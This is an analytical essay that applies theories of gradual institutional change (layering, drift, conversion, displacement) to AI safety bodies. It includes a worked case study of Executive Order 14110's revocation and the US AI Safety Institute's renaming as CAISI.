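# Veto points and interpretive discretion as predictors of how AI safety bodies erode

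## Four ways institutions change and the two conditions that predict them

Political scientists use the word "institution" for the laws, agencies and standing rules that structure public life. For a long time they wrote mostly about how institutions begin and collapse, but more recently some have written about the slow change in between. *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (Mahoney and Thelen, 2010) proposes that the form of this change depends on two conditions: how well an institution's defenders can block change, and how much discretion its rules leave to the people who interpret and enforce them.

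The idea applies to AI safety bodies. Since 2023 several governments have set up offices to test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, or have passed laws that make developers manage the risks of their models. A later government that dislikes what it inherited could abolish the office. It could keep the office but set up something alongside it that takes away its work. It could do nothing while the technology changes and the rules fall out of date. Or it could keep the office, its name and its legal text, but assign the staff to other work. Only abolition is sure to make the news, but any of the four can end in erosion, meaning the loss of the office's safety function, whether or not its name and rules survive.

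Gradual change can transform an institution. The British House of Lords, Mahoney and Thelen's opening case, grew out of thirteenth-century consultations between the Crown and powerful landowners, and by the early nineteenth century it was a hereditary chamber at the centre of British politics. The early Labour Party wanted to abolish it, but Labour governments passed up several chances to do so in the twentieth century. Instead, a Liberal government cut the chamber's powers in 1911, a Conservative one added life peers in 1958, and a Labour one removed most of the hereditary members around the end of the century. By the 2000s, the Lords had become notable defenders of civil liberties.

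Rules distribute money and power, so they leave some people worse off, and those people have a lasting reason to look for gaps between a rule and its application. They can usually find some, because drafters cannot foresee every situation and the officials and judges who apply a rule are often not the people who wrote it.

### What becomes of the old rules

Mahoney and Thelen distinguish four modes of change, drawn from earlier work by Wolfgang Streeck and Thelen. The modes differ in what happens to the old rules and in whether anyone adds new ones.

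In displacement, new rules replace old ones. This can happen abruptly, as in a revolution, or slowly. In China and Cuba, market institutions grew up in competition with the state-run economy, and people defected to them a few at a time.

In layering, new rules go on top of or beside the old ones and change how the old ones work. For example, a legislature might add vouchers to a school system without repealing anything, so that parents can spend public money at a school of their choice. But neighbourhood schools and their local financing rely on families using those schools, so the old arrangement gets harder to maintain as families leave.

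Drift occurs when rules stay the same but their effect changes because circumstances have changed. As Japan's population moved to the cities, the governing Liberal Democratic Party neglected to reallocate seats in the Diet, the national parliament, to match. This helped the party stay dominant.

In conversion, the rules also stay the same, but people deliberately put them to a new use. The YMCA, for example, began with a mainly religious mission. As society became more secular, new leaders gradually turned it into a broad community organisation from within.

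| | Displacement | Layering | Drift | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does someone remove the old rules? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Does someone neglect the old rules? | – | No | Yes | No |
| Do the old rules have a new effect or use? | – | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does someone introduce new rules? | Yes | Yes | No | No |

A dash means the question does not arise because the old rules are gone. Layering gets a "No" for new effects even though vouchers affect neighbourhood schools. This makes sense if "new effects" refers to how officials interpret and enforce the old rules. Layering does not change that, and the pressure on the schools comes from the added vouchers.

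Drift and conversion both leave the law's wording unchanged, so comparing statutes from year to year will miss them. They can also look alike from outside, because in each case an agency with the same mandate starts producing different results. Drift happens when people neglect to update the law as the world changes, whereas conversion happens when someone deliberately exploits an ambiguity in it.

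### Veto strength and discretion

Veto strength, one of the two conditions, is how well defenders of an institution can block changes to its rules or to the way officials apply them. It can come from a few powerful people or from many veto points, which are stages in a decision where someone can stop a change, such as a vote in a second legislative chamber or a court review. Veto strength also varies by institution. An independent central bank may be able to block a financial reform but have no influence over welfare policy.

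Discretion is the freedom that rules leave to the people who interpret and enforce them. A government may pay unemployment benefit only to people who are "actively seeking work", which leaves an official to decide what counts as seeking. The same line in the US Constitution, which lets Congress regulate commerce among the states, supported labour rights in the 1930s and civil rights laws in the 1960s. Both conditions are matters of degree, and judging them from a legal text requires separate rules.

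Cross the two conditions and there are four combinations, each with its own expected mode of change.

Where defenders have strong vetoes and the rules are precise, Mahoney and Thelen expect layering. Opponents cannot assemble a coalition to repeal the rules, and precise wording leaves them little to reinterpret, but defenders often cannot stop them from adding new rules alongside the old ones. Social Democrats across Europe have kept conservatives from dismantling public pensions but could not stop them from adding voluntary pensions, which conservatives hope will shift the balance toward the voluntary ones in the long run.

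Strong vetoes and loose rules lead to drift. Defenders can again block repeal, and they can also stop an official from openly giving the rules a new purpose, because a veto in this theory covers the application of rules as well as their text. Neglect is much harder to stop, because defenders can't just refuse their consent. They have to get other people to act, for example by amending a threshold or hiring inspectors. Loose rules add to the difficulty, since an agency that enforces less is often still within the law. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces US workplace safety law, has achieved very different results under different presidents, depending on how vigorously it enforced the same statutes. Union organising has likewise fared better or worse depending on whom the president appointed to lead the National Labor Relations Board, which interprets and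 enforces labour law.

Weak vetoes and precise rules lead to displacement, in which new rules replace the old ones. Opponents cannot get a different outcome by reinterpreting precise rules, so their only option is to replace them, and nobody has the power to stop that.

Weak vetoes and loose rules lead to conversion. Opponents might be able to repeal the rules, but they have little need to, because the wording already allows most of what they want. In the early 1980s, France's Socialist government passed the Auroux laws to strengthen trade unions in the workplace. The laws were ambiguous enough that employers could set up forms of representation inside individual firms that competed with the unions, and collective bargaining ended up weaker. Mahoney and Thelen take the case from the political scientist Chris Howell, who traced the ambiguity to the differing aims of the coalition that passed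 the laws.

An imaginary AI office shows how the predictions differ. If a minister founds it by decree and lists exactly which models it must test and how, a hostile successor can revoke the decree with a signature and has no subtler option, so replacement is likely. If the decree only asks the office to "support the safe development of AI", the successor has less reason to revoke it, because a new director can decide that "safe" means secure against foreign spies. Now suppose that either text is in a statute that two chambers would have to amend, and that the office has allies who watch what its director does. The successor's best hope is then to add a new law or a competing programme alongside the statute if it is detailed, or to leave posts unfilled and tests out of date if it is vague.

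Mahoney and Thelen present these as tendencies, and measuring their strength would require more cases than they studied. The reasoning about neglect seems the strongest, since the power to block changes does not include the power to make them. The claim that strong defenders can also stop conversion is weaker because it assumes that people who can veto legislation have similar control over how officials apply a statute from day to day, which they often lack.

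### The people who bring change about

Institutional change requires agents as well as conditions. Mahoney and Thelen describe four types of change agent, sorted by whether they want to preserve an institution's rules and whether they follow them. Each type tends to thrive under one combination of the two conditions.

Insurrectionaries want to get rid of the rules and campaign openly against them. They do best where vetoes are weak and discretion is low, the conditions that favour displacement. Subversives also want the rules gone, but they follow them and hide how much they want change. They do best where vetoes are strong and discretion is low, and they usually bring about layering. In Brazil under military rule, advocates of locally run health care worked inside the centralised system and built a municipal alternative within it, which became fully visible only when democracy returned.

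Symbionts live off an institution that others made. The parasitic kind need the institution to survive but use it in ways that defeat its purpose, and they flourish where vetoes are strong and discretion is high, the setting for drift. Kenya's system of land titles is the example. Swindlers sold forged documents to people who trusted official paper, and politicians let them carry on and later joined in, trading protection of property for political support. Each fraud used up some of the trust on which the next one depended. (There is also a mutualistic kind, who bend the letter of the rules in order to serve their spirit, and they usually make an institution stronger.)

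Opportunists have no settled view of the institution and use whatever it offers. Where vetoes are weak and discretion is high, they drive conversion. Most of the time, though, they do nothing, which in practice helps the defenders and is one reason why changing an institution is usually harder than defending it.

These are roles, and one person can play several. A minister might campaign to abolish an AI office, fail in parliament, and spend the following year quietly sponsoring its competitor. The two conditions already favour some roles over others, so an observer does not have to measure the agents as a third condition. The agents are more useful as a check on the explanation. If the explanation is drift, somebody should have been content to leave the rules in place while their effect faded.

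### Hacker's table and why it differs

Mahoney and Thelen adapted their table "with modifications" from the political scientist Jacob Hacker, though the modifications are large. In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004), Hacker asked why American social programmes had mostly survived decades of attack and yet protected people against a shrinking share of the risks they faced. He reasoned that anyone who dislikes a policy can work within it or try to replace it, and that the choice depends on how hard the policy is to change formally, given the political system, and how hard it is to change from inside.

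| Veto strength | Discretion | Mahoney and Thelen | Their typical agent | Hacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Low | Layering | Subversives | Drift |
| Strong | High | Drift | Parasitic symbionts | Conversion |
| Weak | Low | Displacement | Insurrectionaries | Layering |
| Weak | High | Conversion | Opportunists | Formal revision |

The tables disagree in every row. ("Formal revision" covers reform, replacement and elimination, so it is wider than displacement but includes it.)

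Hacker expects drift where a policy is hard both to revise formally and to reinterpret from within. In 1974 Congress passed a law on workplace benefits with a little-noticed clause that barred states from regulating health plans that employers financed directly. Companies rushed to set up such plans, partly to avoid pooling medical risks with other firms. When state governments later tried to extend health coverage, the clause hindered them, and employers only had to keep Congress from revising it.

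In his account, conversion happens when the legislature is stuck but the people who run a policy have latitude. US tax law left employers nearly free to decide what kind of pension to offer, and they moved from pensions with a guaranteed income to accounts in which the worker carries the investment risk. One step in that shift was a reinterpretation of section 401(k), which Congress had added to the tax code in 1978 with little debate. In 1981 a benefits specialist pressed the tax authority to rule that the section covered plans into which workers paid their own wages. The authority agreed, and companies adopted the plans in large numbers.

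Layering requires a political opening and an existing policy that is too well defended to remove. Conservatives used such openings in the early 1980s, the late 1990s and the early 2000s to create tax-favoured private accounts alongside Social Security, the public pension. Formal revision requires the same kind of opening and a policy that is malleable and poorly defended. Hacker's example is the 1996 overhaul of cash assistance for the poor, which recipients were too weakly organised to resist.

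The four answers differ partly because the inputs, though similar, are not identical. Hacker's political barriers, such as second chambers, presidential vetoes and polarised parties, obstruct formal change. Conversion bypasses these barriers, so opponents facing a deadlocked legislature turn to the administrators instead. Mahoney and Thelen's vetoes also cover how officials apply a rule, so a defender with that kind of veto can block conversion.

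The two tables also classify an institution's supporters differently. Hacker groups them with discretion, so one of his columns holds policies with precise rules and strong support, and the other holds policies with loose rules and weak support. Mahoney and Thelen count powerful supporters as part of veto strength. Moving supporters from discretion to veto strength removes much of the conflict between the tables. A precise policy with strong supporters and an open legislature is a case of layering in Hacker's table, and also in Mahoney and Thelen's if those supporters are strong enough to count as veto players. A loose policy with weak supporters and a blocked legislature is a case of conversion in Hacker's table, and also in Mahoney and Thelen's if nobody can stop officials from reinterpreting it.

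Where vetoes are weak and discretion is high, Hacker disagrees with Mahoney and Thelen less than it seems. He calls such a policy highly vulnerable to formal revision, but he grants that people who can easily get what they want within a policy may not bother to challenge it, even when a challenge would be easy. Mahoney and Thelen use the same argument to predict conversion.

The two sides do disagree about drift. Mahoney and Thelen count slack enforcement as drift, and slack enforcement requires discretion. Hacker attributes drift to rigidity, because a rule that no one can amend or reinterpret cannot adapt as circumstances change. Hacker's view seems stronger, and the Japanese electoral districts support it. A fixed number of seats per district leaves officials nothing to interpret, so the case appears to belong under low discretion, where Mahoney and Thelen's table predicts layering rather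 than drift. An AI law would raise the same problem if it applied only to models trained with more than a stated amount of computing power. That threshold would be precise, but it would go out of date as soon as developers learned to build dangerous models with less.

Hacker also noticed that veto points help anyone who wants to block change, including an institution's opponents. This is easy to miss in the later table, where vetoes belong mainly to the defenders. The many veto points in American government made it hard for conservatives to cut social programmes but easy for them to stop anyone from updating those programmes. A divided legislature that protects an AI safety law from repeal may also block the amendments the law needs to stay useful.

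Thelen later narrowed these definitions with Hacker and Pierson in *Drift and conversion* (2015). In their account, drift occurs when people deliberately keep rules in place while a changing context alters the rules' effects. The US federal minimum wage is a fixed sum that is not indexed to inflation, so it loses value as prices rise unless Congress acts. Drift depends on how sensitive an institution's effects are to its context, whether its design encourages updating, and how easily opponents can block an update. They do not list interpretive discretion as a factor. Conversion occurs when political actors redirect an institution towards purposes beyond its original intent. Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 to break up business trusts "in restraint of trade", but corporations later convinced federal courts that union organising restrained trade too.

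Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, narrowed the meaning of "drift" again. They reserve it for cases in which the formal rules stay fixed, and their core definition also excludes changes in how people interpret those rules, though they concede that drift and conversion often overlap in practice. Failing to add inspectors as the population grows is drift, but a new agency head's order that inspectors stand down looks more like conversion. Some of what Mahoney and Thelen described at OSHA and the labour board would therefore change category. The same distinction applies to an AI testing office, where keeping the budget flat while models multiply is drift, and a director's decision to remove dangerous capabilities from the test list is conversion.

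This makes the theory harder to use for prediction. Together, the two tables allow layering, drift and conversion in an institution with strong vetoes, and rule out only outright replacement. In one with weak vetoes, they rule out only drift. An analyst who chooses the table after seeing the outcome can therefore explain almost anything. A fair test has to fix the table beforehand and specify what the veto can block, because a statute may be very hard to repeal but very easy to reinterpret.

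The modes can also follow one another. Hacker expected that if any of them weakened a policy's supporters or its ability to reach its goals, the policy would be easier to convert, alter or eliminate later. By the time someone proposes to close an office that has drifted for some years, it may have few defenders left and less veto strength than it started with.

### Change can strengthen an institution

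Neither table implies that change is for the worse. Congress created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) in the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to act against discrimination at work. The provision nearly failed, and the compromise that passed created a weak commission that could investigate and conciliate but not compel. Its officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, and judges read the law broadly. Mahoney and Thelen, who take the case from Robert Lieberman, count the result among the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. The "defenders of the status quo" here were the people who had wanted a weak commission, and they could not prevent a broad reading of the rules they had settled for.

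Officials can use the same latitude in the other direction, as the commission did twice in 2026 without needing an act of Congress. It withdrew several decades-old guidance documents on voluntary affirmative action plans after concluding that they were inconsistent with the employment part of the 1964 Act, according to Law360's *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance*. In October it voted to rescind guidance from 2012 on job applicants with criminal histories, according to Colvin (2026), *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*.

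Drift can also expand a policy. In the four American cases that Galvin and Hacker study, drift expanded welfare and disability insurance but shrank labour law and health care.

"Erosion" is therefore a judgement that an observer adds to the theory, and it requires a standard. Hacker judged American social programmes by whether they still gave people the inclusive protection against risk that had once defined their goals. For an AI safety body, the matching question is whether anyone still does the safety work it was founded to do. Founders do not always agree on what that work was. Many institutions begin as what Mahoney and Thelen call "ambiguous compromises", in which people agree on a means but want different ends. If a government founded an office both to make AI safe and to help the national AI industry, a turn towards industry will look like erosion to one founder and an overdue rebalancing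 to another. Even abolishing an office may not erode safety work. A government that closes a small testing office and gives its work to a regulator with legal powers has displaced the office, but the regulator may do the safety work better.

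## How to read veto strength and discretion from a legal text

Mahoney and Thelen do not explain how to measure veto strength or discretion. They note that discretion has many sources, but set those aside and ask what follows when it is high or low. Anyone applying the theory to an AI safety body therefore needs questions they can answer by reading a law, an order or a budget.

### Who has to agree

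A reader can assess veto strength by identifying who must agree to rewrite the rule, who must agree to apply it differently, and who must agree to end its funding. The answers can differ a lot for the same body.

The table ranks six common legal forms from the weakest protection to the strongest.

| Legal form | To rewrite the rule | To apply it differently | To withdraw the money |
|---|---|---|---|
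| Office created by a department | The minister or secretary | The office's director or the minister | The minister, within the department's budget |
| US executive order | The president | The president, or the agency heads who carry it out | Agency heads, within the budgets Congress gives them |
| Line in a US appropriations act | House, Senate and president, but most lines lapse after a year | The agency, within the line's wording | House, Senate or president, by refusing to renew it |
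| Statute in a parliament with a single-party majority | The governing party | Ministers, subject to the courts | The governing party |
| EU regulation | Commission, Parliament and a qualified majority of member states | Commission or national authorities, subject to the EU's courts | Parliament and member states, in the annual budget |
| US statute | House, 60 of 100 senators and president | The agency, subject to the courts | House, Senate or president, by refusing to renew it |

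The first two are nearly tied, because one signature is enough in both cases. When a president revokes the order that led to an office, the office does not always close, since the department may have set it up under its own powers. So a coder has to find the document that actually created the body.

A veto protects whatever happens when nobody acts. A statute stays in force by default but a one-year appropriation runs out, so the veto points that protect an American law can also block the money to carry it out. Congress often softens this by passing stopgap bills that extend the previous year's sums. Where the sum appears also matters, because a figure in the act itself binds the agency, whereas agencies follow a figure in a committee's report mostly out of custom and prudence.

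A statute gives much less protection in London than in Washington. A British government with a majority in the Commons can repeal an act, and the Lords can delay most bills for about a year but cannot stop them. The government still has to act in public to change the statute, and ministers have to obey it until then.

Separating the last two forms takes more than counting veto points. Hacker, drawing on the political scientist George Tsebelis, points out that policies are more stable when the groups that must agree are far apart in ideology and each is united. If one party holds the House, the Senate and the presidency, those three veto points may do little to prevent change. The other party's veto then usually comes from the Senate's rule that 60 members must agree to end debate on most bills, though special budget procedures avoid it. In the EU, the Commission has to propose a change, and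 a majority of the Parliament and 55% of member states with 65% of the population have to accept it. No single government can block that, so a coalition to weaken a regulation can form without its firmest defenders. This is a reason to score the US statute slightly higher. Many EU regulations also let the Commission amend an annex or a threshold by a lighter procedure, and those parts need a lower score than the rest.

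To use Hacker's table, a coder needs to know only whether defenders can block a rewrite of the rules, but Mahoney and Thelen's table also requires knowing whether they can block a change in how the rules are applied. This second question hardly matters when the rules are precise, because officials have little room to apply them differently. When the rules are loose, a coder should enter "strong" in Mahoney and Thelen's table only if defenders can block both kinds of change. If defenders can block only a rewrite, the table gives no single prediction, so no outcome should count as a success for it.

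Neither table covers funding, which needs a separate entry because a body can lose its budget without any change to its legal text.

### What the wording leaves open

A reader can begin judging discretion by looking at the verbs. "The director shall test" creates a duty, while "the director may test" only gives permission, so a director who never tests anything under the second wording has broken no rule. But "shall" constrains an office little when the verb after it is vague. An office that "shall promote" safe AI could meet that duty by publishing a newsletter.

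The next things to look for are named outputs and dates. If an office must publish a report on each model within 60 days, an outsider can check on day 61 whether it did, but nobody can check a duty to "advance the science of AI safety" that way. Definitions matter too, especially the definition of "safety", which might refer to mass casualties, biased hiring or foreign espionage. If the text leaves the term undefined, whoever runs the office will decide what it covers.

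Numerical thresholds, such as the amount of computing power above which a law covers a model, are harder to score. If the legislature fixes the number, officials cannot raise it to exempt the models that matter, but they also cannot lower it. An agency that sets the number can do both. A drafter could also let the agency lower the threshold but not raise it, which would allow updating and close off one route to erosion.

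A legal text can be long without being precise, and Hacker suggests looking at who carries it out. He places public pensions at the low end of discretion, because a formula sets each worker's benefit from their career and earnings and officials have little to decide. Tax breaks for workplace benefits are at the high end, because they leave nearly everything to employers. Even a long AI law belongs near the tax breaks if it lets each developer write its own safety plan.

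A legal duty constrains an agency more if somebody can sue to enforce it. In the United States, a plaintiff generally needs a concrete injury, and courts will order an agency to act only where the law requires a specific action. A developer waiting for a licence could meet both conditions, but a citizen with a general worry about AI usually could not. An office that issues no licences and imposes no fines may therefore neglect even a clear duty for years without court review. Whether anyone can sue also affects veto strength, because a lawsuit is one of the few ways defenders can block a change in how the law is applied.

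### Loper Bright and ambiguous statutes

Ambiguous statutes used to give American agencies more discretion than they do now. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 case, a court that found a statute silent or ambiguous had to accept the agency's reading if it was permissible, even if the judges would have read the statute differently. The U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), holding that the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how courts review agencies, requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Judges may still consider an agency's view, especially if the agency adopted it when the statute was new and has kept to it since.

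Overruling *Chevron* makes it harder to convert a statute by reinterpreting it. *Chevron* had let agencies change their readings from one administration to the next, and the majority objected to that. Judges now have little reason to respect the reading of a director who redefines "safety" ten years after a statute was passed. But an agency that stretches an old statute to cover a new AI risk must also persuade a judge, so the decision does not favour safety laws as such.

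Agencies still have a good deal of discretion. Congress can give an agency the power to define a term. As an example, the U.S. Supreme Court cited a nuclear law that requires firms to report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as the regulator defines it. Congress can also choose flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". In those cases, judges decide the limits of the agency's power and check that its decision was reasoned. They also still defer to the agency's policy choices and findings of fact.

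A coder should distinguish unclear wording in a statute from a power that Congress delegated to an agency. Judges now have most of the discretion over unclear wording, while the agency has most of the discretion over how to use a delegated power. In practice, this distinction matters only where someone can bring a case, and it has little bearing on an office that has no statute to interpret.

### How founders have designed AI bodies

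By these measures, the first AI safety institutes were vulnerable from the start. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) group the British, American and Japanese institutes together in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*. Britain's sat in its science and technology department, the American one in the Commerce Department's standards agency, and Japan's in an agency under the economy ministry. None had regulatory powers. They see this lack of powers largely as an advantage, because the institutes could stay small, expert and quick, and avoid the political fights that regulators attract. But such an office usually depends on a minister's continued support.

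The mandates, which Araujo and colleagues describe as clear, specified the subject, the safety of advanced AI, but were much looser about what work the institutes would do. In its strategic vision, the American institute planned a range of projects, "some of which may seek to" test models before release. That wording would score high on discretion, because the institute could drop the tests without departing from it. When the survey appeared in October 2024, only the British institute had published substantial work on concrete evaluations.

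Institutes without regulatory powers also need developers to hand over their models voluntarily. A company can stop a test by withdrawing its consent, even if no government rule changes, and neither table covers that consent. Araujo and colleagues suggest that companies cooperated partly because they expected stricter enforcement if they refused. If so, a government could weaken its institute just by making clear that no stricter rules were coming.

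The survey also collected criticisms of the institutes that a later government could cite. Some critics thought the institutes specialised too narrowly and neglected national competitiveness, which would be a reason to give them a new mission. Others thought they duplicated existing standards bodies, which would be a reason to close them. Making institutes easy to change can also favour safety. In Singapore, the government repurposed an existing research centre to work more on safety and evaluations.

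Stix (2021) considered such choices in *Foundations for the Future*, before any of these institutes existed. Stix advises founders to settle a body's purpose early and sets out four possible roles: coordinating other people's efforts, analysing information, developing policy proposals, and investigating compliance with the rules. Some of these roles are easier to redirect than others. People who commission an analyst's work can steer it through the questions they pose, and if the information is not public, those who supply it can influence the work too. An investigator checks against outside rules, so a change of purpose is easier to notice. But Stix thinks investigators are mainly worth having once the rules are binding, and in most countries binding AI rules came later than the institutes or do not exist.

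Stix also argues that a body which develops policy may need a mandate that outlasts election cycles. Several governments had tried adding a commissioner for future generations, and most of those attempts soon failed. This is in tension with another claim in the paper, that institutions are difficult to change once they exist. That claim seems right for bodies with a statute and organised supporters, but much less so for an office that a minister can close.

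### Two invented mandates

Imagine two American testing bodies. Congress creates the first by statute:

> The Director shall test every AI model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train for its ability to help users make biological or chemical weapons, and shall publish the result within 60 days of receiving the model. No developer may release such a model before then. A developer whose result is overdue may ask a federal court to order its publication.

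The Commerce Secretary creates the second by a departmental order:

> The Office will support the safe and trustworthy development of AI. It may evaluate models, as appropriate, and may advise industry and other agencies on emerging risks.

| | Detailed statute | Loose order |
|---|---|---|
| To rewrite the rule | House, 60 senators and president | Secretary |
| To apply it differently | Director, but developers can sue over delays | Director or Secretary |
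| To withdraw the money | House, Senate or president, by refusing to renew it | Secretary |
| Veto strength | Strong | Weak |
| Discretion | Low | High |
| Mahoney and Thelen predict | Layering | Conversion |
| Hacker predicts | Drift | Formal revision |

Discretion under the statute is low but not zero. The text specifies which models the director tests, for what and by when, but not how difficult the tests must be, so an easy test would comply. The right to sue doesn't prevent easy tests, because it belongs to developers, who want quick results and have no reason to demand difficult ones.

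Layering would be possible without new legislation. A president who disliked the statute could order another part of the government to set up a friendlier testing programme and encourage the best staff to move there. Drift would take even less effort, because the 10²⁶ threshold would go out of date by itself and opponents in the Senate would only have to block attempts to lower it, so drift looks like the more likely outcome.

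Hacker's prediction of drift also depends on strong supporters, though, which a new law has had little time to gain. He finds that policies last longer when they benefit large organised groups or people build long-term plans around them, but a weapons test mainly benefits members of the public who will never hear of it.

For the loose order, the two predictions differ over whether a hostile Secretary would replace it. The change is conversion if the order stays the same while staff move from weapons tests to helping exporters. It is formal revision if the Secretary issues a new order with a new mission, even if the office keeps its rooms, staff and most of its name.

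If the loose wording were in a statute, rewriting it would take 60 senators, but the text would require nothing specific, so nobody could sue a director who changed the office's work. Hacker's table predicts conversion in this case. Mahoney and Thelen's table predicts drift if the office's allies can restrain the director by some other means, and makes no single prediction if they cannot. Hacker's prediction seems safer here.

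### Why the coding has to come first

If an analyst codes veto strength and discretion after learning the outcome, no case can contradict the theory. Suppose the office under the loose order ends up helping exporters. An analyst who knows this will reread the order, notice the words "support" and "as appropriate", and conclude that discretion was high. The analyst could do the same with almost any text, because Mahoney and Thelen regard ambiguity as a lasting feature of rules, even formal ones, and a determined reader will find some in any institution that someone has converted. Veto strength has the same problem, since analysts may be tempted to infer from a body's survival that it had strong defenders.

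Capoccia (2016), in *When Do Institutions “Bite”?*, similarly argued that theories of gradual change offer a good vocabulary for how people renegotiate institutions but are less developed on how institutions themselves affect the outcome. The wording of the rules explains nothing if "discretion" just means whatever people managed to get away with.

The remedy is to code each AI body's original order or law, and write down both tables' predictions, before looking at later events. The coder should answer the same questions in the same order for every body. If a legislature amends the text, the new coding applies only to what happens after the amendment. The coder should also update party majorities when a new government takes office, before it has done anything to the body.

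Classifying the outcome requires separate rules. In *From metaphors to measures*, Rocco and Thurston (2013) argued that work on drift, conversion and layering had not produced clear empirical indicators for telling them apart. They proposed observable indicators for several of these processes and checked them against existing studies of political economy. The definitions of these processes suggest what to look for in an AI testing body.

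Displacement leaves a dated repeal or revocation. In layering, the old text stays in force alongside a new law or programme, and the addition erodes the old body only if it starts to draw staff, money or companies away.

Drift and conversion take more research to identify. In drift, the text and the instructions stay the same while coverage slowly falls, as when an office keeps testing ten models a year while the number of powerful models grows from twelve to fifty. Failed attempts to update the rules, such as a bill that died in committee or a budget request that the treasury refused, suggest that somebody wanted the drift. Conversion usually begins with an event that can be dated, such as the arrival of a new director, a memo, a revised work plan or job advertisements for different skills. A sudden change in what the office tests after such an event points to conversion.

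Coding in this order does not remove hindsight bias. Anyone who reads a 2023 founding document in December 2026 probably knows roughly what became of the body, and may lean towards answers that fit that outcome. Recording the exact words behind each score helps, because a reader who disagrees can point to them, but a second coder who has not followed AI policy would help more.

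## Executive Order 14110 and the US testing centre that outlived it

In the autumn of 2023, President Joe Biden's administration created two safety measures that a successor could easily undo. On 30 October Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report on their largest AI models. Two days later the Commerce Department announced a US AI Safety Institute to test such models. The order set out precise duties while the institute had a loose mandate, so comparing them is a fairly direct test of how much wording matters when vetoes are weak. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, but the institute survives under its third name.

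### What the two texts required

Section 4.2 of the order required the Commerce Secretary to collect reports from any company training or planning to train a "dual-use foundation model". The term covered broadly capable models that could do well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Companies had to describe their training plans and how they protected the work from sophisticated attackers. They also had to disclose who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

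Until Commerce wrote its own technical criteria, the reporting duty covered every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. No publicly known model had reached the higher figure when Biden signed the order. Anyone who acquired a computing cluster above a stated size also had to report it.

Commerce could raise or lower these thresholds, which gave its officials some discretion. Discretion still scores low because a company could work out whether the duty applied to it and what it had to send. Biden's legal power to request information about AI came from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president demand information from industry for national defence but did not oblige later presidents to continue his requests.

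The Commerce Department put the institute inside its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute's stated mission was to help "advance the science of AI safety", and its early plans did not commit it to testing any particular model. The order gave NIST several jobs, such as writing guidelines for red-team tests, but did not mention the institute, so revoking the order would not close the institute.

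| | The order's reporting duty | The institute |
|---|---|---|
| To rewrite the rule | President | Commerce Secretary |
| To apply it differently | President or Commerce Secretary | Director or Commerce Secretary |
| To withdraw the money | Commerce Secretary, within the budget Congress gives | Commerce Secretary, within the budget Congress gives |
| Veto strength | Weak | Weak |
| Discretion | Low | High |
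| Mahoney and Thelen predict | Displacement | Conversion |
| Hacker predicts | Layering | Formal revision |

Hacker's prediction for the order is less certain than it looks in the table, because it assumes that a policy has strong supporters, but few people had much to lose if the reporting duty ended.

### How Trump replaced the order

Republicans campaigned openly against the order, as Mahoney and Thelen's insurrectionaries do, and promised in their 2024 platform to repeal it. Trump did so in a single document that also cancelled dozens of Biden's other orders. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made American dominance in AI the goal of federal policy. He directed officials to review everything the government had done under the old order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new goal. He also called for an action plan within 180 days.

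The reporting duty might have lasted longer as a final regulation, which would have needed its own repeal. Commerce proposed a regulation in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but had not finalized it when Biden left office.

Nothing replaced the duty for sixteen months, and the arrangement Trump set up in June 2026 is voluntary. Displacement only half fits this part of the order, because the old rule ended but no binding rule replaced it.

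More of the rules on the government's own use of AI survived. The White House's Office of Management and Budget had issued one memorandum in March 2024 on how agencies may use AI and another that autumn on how they buy it. Trump's order gave the office 60 days to revise both, and the replacements came out in April 2025. The old memorandum on use had set minimum practices for "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" systems. The new one merged these into one class, "high-impact" AI, and dropped some requirements, including a duty to look for and reduce unequal effects on different groups. It kept testing before use, impact assessments, monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal.

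A statute accounts for part of the difference. The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires the Office of Management and Budget to give agencies guidance on AI, so Trump's officials could rewrite the guidance but could not eliminate it. No statute required anyone to collect reports on training runs.

Displacement is still the best label for what happened to the order as a whole, and Mahoney and Thelen's table predicted it. But the label explains little about erosion, because two parts of the order were displaced on the same day, and one lost its entire safety function while the other kept most of it.

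### A new mission in June 2025

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the department's statement, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards."

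The centre was given a new list of tasks when it was renamed, according to SSTI, an American non-profit that follows innovation policy. It would be industry's main contact in the government for testing and research on commercial AI. It would also make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for capabilities that threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

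Those tests continued the institute's work. The list of six tasks did not include the word "safety", and three of the tasks concerned foreign countries: comparing American AI with that of adversaries, looking for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, and defending American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

Some people who wanted AI safety work to continue were relieved. Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the institute's core mission would continue under a new name. On paper this was a fair reading, since the tests for the gravest dangers had survived. The list omitted broader questions about AI's effects on society and the risk that a model might escape its developer's control, although the words "such as" left room for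 that risk.

In July 2025 the White House published the action plan that Trump had asked for, which gave the centre much of its concrete work. The centre was to test leading models for national security risks with the models' developers, and to build up a stock of such tests with the security agencies. It was also to help a military research agency study how to interpret and control AI systems. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in a set of NIST slides titled *AI Incident Management*, quote a further task from the plan, to work with industry so that standards for responding to cyber incidents cover AI failures.

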